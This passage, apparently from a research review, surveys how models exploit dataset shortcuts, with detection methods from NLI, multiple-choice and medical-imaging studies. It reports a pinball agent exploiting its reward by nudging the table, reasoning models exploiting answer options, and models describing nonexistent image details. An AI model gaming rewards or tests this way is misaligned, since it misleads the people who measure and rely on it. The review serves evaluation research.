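Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so ablating any one of them would have affected few cases. The hypothesis-only models picked up all of them at once, along with sentence length, without anyone having to suspect a specific cue first, such as mentions of people sleeping.

The FN+ result shows this even better, because that dataset has few giveaway words. Poliak and colleagues read 200 of its hypotheses and found that bad substitutions had produced ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations", mostly among those labelled "not entailed". The model seems to have used grammaticality as a cue. Among entailed hypotheses, 88% of those it classified correctly were grammatical, compared with 68% of those it misclassified. Among hypotheses that were not entailed,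 38% of those it misclassified were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it classified correctly.

However, a high score doesn't always come from an artifact. Many SPR hypotheses say that something was sentient, and the model correctly accepted this for "Mr. Falls" and rejected it for "the campaign". These judgments rely on knowledge about the world, which makes the premise unnecessary but would still work on data from another source.

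Deleting the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right does not reliably fix the dataset either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, making it a cue for those labels.

### Cues that need both halves

A low score from a partial-input baseline is much less informative than a high one. Feng and colleagues showed this by building datasets with obvious artifacts that the baselines miss. In one, they made three copies of each SNLI example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels and can't do better than chance, while a model with the full input can find the answer in the premise. Adding a premise-only baseline would expose this artifact.

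Their next dataset defeats both baselines. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

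Each row and each column contains every label once. Let $a$ be the premise's code word, $b$ the hypothesis's code word and $y$ the label. If the nine combinations are equally common, then

$$\Pr(y \mid a) = \Pr(y \mid b) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

although $a$ and $b$ together determine $y$ with certainty. If the dataset consists of nothing but these nine combinations, no model that gets only one half can beat chance, however large it is or however long it trains. A model with both halves can score 100% without understanding a word of English.

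To look for such cues in real data, Feng and colleagues trained versions of BERT on SNLI. The version given both sentences got 88.28% right, and the version given only the hypothesis got 70.10%. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%. That gain of 4.5 points amounts to 15% of the "hard" cases, the 29.9% that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

In one of these cases, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but the model given the extra word correctly answered "contradiction". The training cases it treated as most similar included captions of children smiling at a camera. A person who saw only "camera" and "The young boy is crying" would not call them contradictory. But "camera" comes from the premise and is weak evidence of a contradiction, because people tend to smile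 for photographs. Some of the 15% may therefore reflect such evidence rather than an artifact, so this result is less clear-cut than the one with code words.

Gururangan and colleagues had already reported another pattern that a hypothesis-only model can't learn, because it doesn't see the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other cases. If the labels were equally common, a rule that always answers "entailment" in such cases would be right about 96% of the time. But it would wrongly label "the man bit the dog" as entailed by "the dog bit the man."

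These blind spots matter when developers use partial-input baselines to build a dataset. SWAG, a multiple-choice test, uses wrong answers that a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers could not easily reject. BERT, which had the full input, then solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that this procedure may make a dataset just hard enough to defeat the classifiers used to build it.

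Single ablations miss redundant cues, such as "nobody" and "sleeping" in the same hypothesis. A hypothesis-only model catches these because it can learn both. Partial-input baselines miss cues that depend on both parts of the input, such as the code words. An ablation works well there, because replacing B with D when the premise contains A would change the answer of a model that relies on the codes from "entailment" to "neutral". Both methods miss a cue that depends on both parts and that nobody suspects.

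### What a model could do and what it does

Gururangan and colleagues also concluded that existing models that read both sentences rely heavily on artifacts. They divided the SNLI test set into easy cases, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy cases and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests this reliance, but cases with an obvious hypothesis may also be easier for a model that compares the two sentences properly.

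Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on SNLI. It scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then chose cases that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote only the premise so that the right answer changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

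As with the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues built, a model that relied only on the unchanged part would get nearly everything wrong. These are the accuracies of the model that read both sentences, with 50 edited cases for each change of label:

| Old label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
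| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

On 300 further edits for a related task, accuracy was about 75%. So RoBERTa clearly used the premise, even though it had learned from data full of artifacts and could have got 70% without it. But its average in the table is 73%, well below its 91% on ordinary cases, and in one row it was wrong more often than right. The edited cases may be harder for other reasons, but artifacts probably still influenced some answers. Srikanth and Rudinger treat a high partial-input score as a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input. Finding out whether it does requires testing that model on the whole input.

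### When language models write the data

Developers now often use language models to write data they once bought from online workers. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions SNLI's workers received. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It classified 96% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, 91% of Llama's and 86% of Mistral's, compared with 72% of the workers'.

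The models' hypotheses had patterns similar to the workers' but were more repetitive. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by putting people in water, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in a set of 133,629 pairs. The best ten words classified over 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly, whereas the best ten for the human-written data barely beat the majority-class baseline. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the examples in the instructions.

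Checking individual pairs would not have revealed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample of GPT-4's pairs, slightly more than in a sample from SNLI. Mentioning a pool is a valid way to contradict a sentence about a hiking trip, and "pool" becomes a cue only because GPT-4 used it so often.

### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice tests allow a similar check. The researcher hides the question and leaves only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer this way on several widely used tests:

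| Test | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2, on common misconceptions | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU, on academic subjects | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 41% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro, with questions about images (also hidden) | 51% | 10% |

TruthfulQA v2 was itself meant to remove a shortcut. Other researchers had found that the right answer in the first version was often the odd one out among four options, so the test's makers reduced the options to two. That removed the known cue, but the 83% shows that the remaining options still differ in some systematic way. GoldenSwag, another cleaned-up test, is a subset of HellaSwag. Models that were only prompted with the options, not trained on them, did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But a trained classifier got 93% right on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so the cleaning had made the options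 easier to tell apart.

A clean result is weaker evidence when a model has only been prompted, because training can teach it regularities specific to the test that it couldn't already use. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B got 23% right when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with only the options, and 41% after training. Language models seem to add such regularities here too. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and the trained model's lead over chance was 31 points there, compared with 14 on MMLU.

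Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models ignore the question when it is provided. They paired existing questions so that both had the same two options but different right answers, so a model that uses only the options would score 50%. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on these 820 questions as on the original tests. This suggests that no model ranked where it did because it depended unusually heavily on the options. The rankings reveal little about how much the models depend on the options overall, because a shortcut that helped every model equally would not change their order.

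Newer models do use the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 tests, with and without options. Large models did significantly better when they could reason after reading the options than when they had to write their own answers. When models had to finish reasoning before the options appeared, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they did when writing their own answers.

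A model that answers a multiple-choice question without seeing it can still be using knowledge the test is meant to measure. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options and read samples of the reasoning that three of them wrote. GPT-5 got 55.7% of school science questions right from the options alone. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking the only item in a list that doesn't belong in a kitchen. In other cases the model recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on the science test, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur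 and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence.

### Answering without the image

Tests of image understanding have the same weakness. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about diagrams, from the text alone. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues removed the images and videos from six tests, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it did better than leading models that had the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

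GPT-5.1 usually did better when Asadi and colleagues removed the images without comment than when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Developers who screen questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss many that it can answer without the image. The models' explanations did not reveal that the images were missing, because they often described details of images that did not exist.

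Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, this removed 77% of the questions. That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. Three models guessing independently at random would get at least one correct answer on 49% of five-option questions. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining questions even with the images, less than the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the filter mainly kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Lucky guesses may also inflate a finding in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), where at least one of five models correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 image questions without the image.

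In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model already knows from what it could learn from patterns in the test. They split a test's questions into five groups, trained a text-only model on four and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been held out once. They compared the result with the same model's score before training.

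On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7. The patterns were easy to find afterwards. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training made almost no difference, but GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the images. The models seem to answer MMMU questions mostly from general knowledge.

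Brown and colleagues also tested the effect of training a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding could therefore have come from the text, although the scores alone don't show that the model ignored the video.

Checks of this kind are becoming routine. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) ran its Polish test of image understanding once without the images and once without the questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, looks for shortcuts by having three language models answer without the question and taking a majority vote. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a test on which six open models got only 1% to 9% right without the image. But all three use prompted models, and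 prompting can miss patterns that a model would learn from training on similar questions. Brown and colleagues point out that even a trained text-only model cannot detect a cue that involves the missing image.

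## Medical images: testing at another hospital

Unlike a partial-input baseline, an external test doesn't require researchers to guess which part of the input holds the cue. They train a model on data from one hospital, then compare its performance on new cases from that hospital (the internal test) with its performance on cases from another (the external test). If performance drops on the external test, the model may rely on something local that is missing or different at the new hospital, but researchers can't tell from the drop alone what that is.

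Hospitals differ in many ways. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols, image compression, patients and labelling practices. Testing at another hospital changes all of these together, which can expose cues that nobody suspected, but a drop in performance then has several possible explanations. The new hospital may have milder cases, which are harder to detect, or its radiologists may diagnose pneumonia more readily. Performance can even rise, for example because the new labels are more accurate, and this can hide the loss from a shortcut that no longer works.

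A change in the disease rate alone can also greatly change the share of a model's alarms that are correct, but it does not affect the AUC (area under the curve), which most of the studies below report. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

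### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and Indiana University's patient care network 3,807. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained the same kind of network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both, with these AUCs:

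| Training data | Internal test | External tests |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Performance fell in all five comparisons, but only three drops were statistically significant. The other two were at Indiana, where just 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real loss.

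The choice of measure also matters. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 1.5% of the NIH model's alarms were correct at NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai. Its AUC was lower at Mount Sinai, but more of its alarms were correct there because pneumonia was much more common.

The combined model's internal score of 0.931 is misleading. When Zech and colleagues scored the model on each hospital separately, it got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. The higher combined score came from comparing patients across hospitals. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set were from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other cases were from NIH. The rule ranks about 74% of pairs correctly and ties on another 25%, which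 gives $0.74 + 0.25/2 \approx 0.86$.

A network can follow such a rule only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Explanation maps, which score how much each part of an image contributed to the output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Because these cues are redundant, a targeted ablation of the token alone might have shown little effect.

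To test the role of disease rates, the researchers drew five samples, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Overall, 5% of the patients in each sample had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
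| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. As the rates diverged, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but the internal gains are clear. This is much stronger evidence for a hospital shortcut than the original drops, because the researchers changed only the disease rates and kept the scanners, patients and labelling practices the same.

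The same problem can arise within one hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues found out how the network could tell the X-rays apart only when they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. An internal test would not expose a model that used this difference.

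### Hip fractures and balanced patients

Researchers with data from only one hospital can still break the link between a suspected cue and the disease by choosing test patients carefully. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of them from patients with a fracture. They also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about hospital routine, such as the scanner, the technician and the priority of the order.

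Models that used only the image predicted all of these variables better than chance. They identified the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) about as well as they predicted a fracture (0.78). The hospital variables alone predicted fractures better (0.89) than the image did.

The researchers then built test sets from the 207 X-rays with fractures and a similar number without. They chose the X-rays without fractures either at random or to match the fracture cases on certain variables, so that those variables no longer predicted a fracture.

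| How the researchers chose X-rays without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched by patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing, so it had been predicting fractures mainly from these variables. Matching by age and sex alone would have made the model look sound. Badgeley and colleagues note that earlier work had matched this way.

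Balancing, like a targeted ablation, requires a list of variables, but it can also remove the influence of unlisted cues correlated with the listed ones. When the researchers matched patients by pain and falls, fractures also became equally common on the two most-used scanners, even though the researchers had not yet matched by scanner. The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 therefore can't be attributed to the patient variables alone.

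The model was also fairly weak. It reduced each image to ten numbers and was trained on only 572 fracture images. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger model that another team had trained in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 whether or not they balanced the patients. The Adelaide team had used about twice as many images, all from emergency patients, and had cropped each one to the hip joint at high resolution. Their data had fewer variables to balance, so the test could have missed some reliance on other variables, but the result suggests that a model can learn to detect the fracture itself.

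### COVID-19 and the worst case

Balancing is impossible if every patient with the disease comes from one source and every patient without it from another. This happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce and researchers combined whatever collections they could find. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The COVID-negative images came from the NIH's 112,120 X-rays, and the COVID-positive ones from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites.

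They also assembled a second dataset that they expected to be less biased. The 96,270 X-rays of negative cases came from one hospital and the 1,596 of positive cases came from several, all in the Valencia region of Spain. The negative and positive X-rays dated from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish data. For models trained on the Spanish data, the average fell further, from 0.995 to 0.70, even though both groups in that data came from the same region. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the two sets of models lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over chance.

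DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. They tried simpler networks, which did no better. The images from scientific papers might also have shown unusually clear signs of disease, so a model could have learned real signs that many Spanish patients lacked. To test this, they relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

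They then used explanation maps to look for the cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. They also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the lungs, but often also the markers and the image borders.

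Once they had these candidates, the researchers could run targeted ablations. In one, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so counting changed diagnoses would have missed the effect on that image. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the predicted probability. Like Pfungst with Clever Hans, the researchers identified possible cues before testing them.

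The models probably did little harm. DeGrave said in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals usually diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

### When the shortcut also works at the new hospital

An external test can detect a shortcut only if the cue is less reliable at the new hospital, so DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing is not enough. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, and report AUCs of at least 0.949 for both tasks, even on the dataset the networks had not been trained on. If either feature correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model could use it in both. Patients' positioning did differ between positive and negative images in a similar way in the two datasets, so some of the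 remaining performance, such as the AUC of 0.76, may also have come from shortcuts.

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray comes from a portable scanner, which hospitals use for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department. Each test below has 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without:

| Test site | Portable X-rays among patients with pneumonia | Portable X-rays among the others | Correct diagnoses |
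|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 90 | 10 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| New hospital with a similar routine | 88 | 12 | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Clinic without portable scanners | 0 | 0 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The model scores only two points lower at the new hospital, which looks like a successful external test, but it misses every case of pneumonia at the clinic. A model that actually detected pneumonia could have the same scores at the first two sites, and testing at ten more hospitals with similar routines would not distinguish the two models.

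In an example from Zech and colleagues, a model could learn to detect chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, because doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube. It might do well at many hospitals and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

External tests depend less than targeted ablations on which cues investigators suspect. In the earlier formula for how much a clean record should reassure us, $c$ was the chance that the cue was on the list. For an external test, $c$ is the chance that the cue works differently at the new site, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Investigators can raise that chance by choosing sites with different equipment, patients and routines, but to choose well they still need some idea of which differences might matter.

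Targeted ablations can catch some shortcuts that external tests miss. *RoentMod*, published in 2026, describes a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the image largely unchanged. Tests with the tool showed that models designed to detect many diseases used signs of one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. An external test could miss this shortcut because diseases that often occur together at one hospital may also do so at others.

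### Detectors for named shortcuts

External tests require a trained model and data from another hospital. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) looks for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. It focuses on two suspected shortcuts, image contrast and sharpness, which vary with the scanner and its software. Cropping an image to the lungs removes text and markers but not these differences.

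They trained their detectors, which they call "detectives", on 46,894 chest X-rays with no signs of disease. They split the images into two random halves, altered the contrast or the sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since neither half showed any disease, the network could succeed only by using the alteration.

The researchers then tested each detector in two ways on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group whose positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and period. The detectors were expected not to separate positive from negative cases in the original images, and their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They were expected to separate the cases easily after the researchers changed the contrast or sharpness of only the positive or only the negative images, and they did so perfectly.

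Zhang and colleagues applied the detectors to four other COVID-19 collections. In COVIDx, a widely available public one, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81. In the other three, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The researchers also trained diagnostic models on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford data and tested both on the other three collections:

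| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The detectors correctly flagged COVIDx, and the model with the lower internal score performed much better on external data. But these results don't show that contrast and sharpness caused the whole drop. COVIDx may contain other cues, and neither detector came close to the diagnostic model's perfect score.

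The method is a new way to test for suspected shortcuts. A detector for contrast, for example, can't find a metal token. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts may exist and suggest building a new detector for each suspected one. Like a partial-input baseline, the detectors test the data, not a diagnostic model.

Quality-control software has the same limitation. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks X-rays for problems chosen by a team of radiologists and data scientists. It can process large collections, and it removes text well. A model trained on images with text to recognise the direction of the X-ray beam became less accurate when the text was removed, whereas models trained on images without text did well either way.

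### Current medical models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which other developers use to build classifiers for particular diseases. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models for tissue slides. Medical centres stain and scan slides differently, and the features from all ten models strongly encoded the centre. Using Phikon-v2's features, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

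To see whether this information affected diagnoses, the researchers used a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among the images with the most similar features, then looked at its mistakes. If the centre didn't matter, about 20% of the images that misled the classifier should have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the most similar misleading images did. de Jong and colleagues also counted how many of each image's 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. Only Virchow2 had more matches for cancer type than for centre, by a ratio of 1.2. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in every model tested, differences in preparation or scanning outweighed the biology for some images.

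The errors are better evidence of a shortcut than the 99.3% accuracy. The network in the pneumonia study could recognise the hospital, but that shows only that the cue was available, because features can contain information that a classifier doesn't use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that removed most of the information about the hospital from a pathology model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that even an untrained network's features reveal where a brain scan was made.

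A drop in performance at a new site doesn't prove that a model uses such a cue either. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) compared eight ways of turning brain scans into features, including four foundation models, on 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets. They trained a simple classifier on 16 datasets to recognise the type of scan and tested it on the one left out. The task is easy within any one dataset, but most of the models did badly on the unseen dataset.

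Removing information about the source of each scan, the obvious suspected cause of the failure, did not improve the results with any of four methods. The difference between two types of scan corresponded to a different pattern of features in each dataset, so a rule learned from 16 datasets didn't fit the seventeenth. Two foundation models trained on many parts of the body transferred well, but two trained specifically on brain scans did no better than an untrained network. The test detected a real failure, but looking for signs of the source would not have revealed its cause.

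Some current models lose little accuracy. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, published in September 2026, took five models trained on one large collection of chest X-rays and tested them on two others. Their AUCs fell by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. However, all three collections come from American hospitals, so the models could still have relied on a cue common to American radiology.

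## Explanation maps and automatic search for failures

A drop in performance at another hospital doesn't identify the cue, so researchers often look for candidates with explanation maps, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their COVID-19 models. They can make a map without naming a cue first, and it could expose a shortcut even in cases the model gets right.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a widely used technique, starts with the model's output and works backwards through the network. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 10 for "horse", and the final unit received 6 of this from one unit in the layer below and 4 from another. LRP credits those two units with 6 and 4 points. It then divides each unit's points among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, and continues until it reaches the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in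 the next layer, and $R_j$ is the credit that unit $j$ received, the credit for unit $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

The total score is preserved at each step, so the pixels' scores add up to the original output: $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. Scores can also be negative. Delzer and Bender show maps for a classifier that learned to associate a bold watermark with smiling. When an unsmiling face had a bold watermark, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the watermark counted against it.

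Gradient maps measure, for each pixel, how much a slight change would alter the model's output. SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the maps for many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Other methods hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. All of these maps show where the model's evidence is, but a person still has to work out which feature at that location the model is using.

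### The tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare a neural network with an older type of classifier based on statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very well on the test pictures. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag, a small copyright notice.

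Targeted ablations then confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened that classifier's response but barely changed the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

They also made maps for a network that had learned to play a pinball video game by reinforcement learning. As training went on, the flippers disappeared from the maps, which led the researchers to a reward exploit. Recordings of the games showed why the flippers had disappeared. The network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch and nudged the table so that the ball rolled over the switch indefinitely.

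Reviewing maps one at a time takes a lot of work, and some maps look fine even when the model has a shortcut, because many inputs don't contain the cue. If a cue affects 1% of pictures, someone who looks at 50 randomly chosen maps has only a 39% chance of seeing it at all. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts maps into groups for a person to review:

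1. Compute a map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Score how similar each pair of maps is, and group maps that are connected through close neighbours.
4. Use the gaps between the eigenvalues of the resulting network of similarities to judge how many distinct groups there are.

For the older classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one, the evidence was the horse and rider, and in another it was hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups were pictures with the source tag, one upright and one wide.

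SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had not noticed this shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. A list of suspected cues based on the original photographs would not have included the padding, because the researchers added it later.

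Both discoveries involved cues with a fixed position, which suits a method that compares maps location by location. A cue that moves around the picture would produce less similar maps. Delzer and Bender note that SpRAy can instead use maps of a network's deeper layers, where units respond to more abstract features. These maps can also separate cues that occupy the same pixels, such as texture and colour. However, they tested SpRAy on small datasets in which the cue almost always matched the class, and it performed poorly on complex features and very small groups.

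### Models trained without labels

Some of the same researchers later looked for shortcuts in models trained without class labels, including foundation models. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to pairs of images, to show which features make a model treat the two images as similar.

PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because they had text on them. A classifier built on its features reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses. It classified every image from the NIH collection correctly, but in the other collection it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. Sorting the results by source would also have revealed these errors, but the explanation maps didn't require anyone to know the sources.

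The general image model CLIP relied on a logo in the corner to match pictures of garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the people holding the fish to match pictures of fish. On a balanced set of fish pictures that all included people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

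The researchers attribute these habits partly to the training methods. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text and faces help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, often just from a person in the middle.

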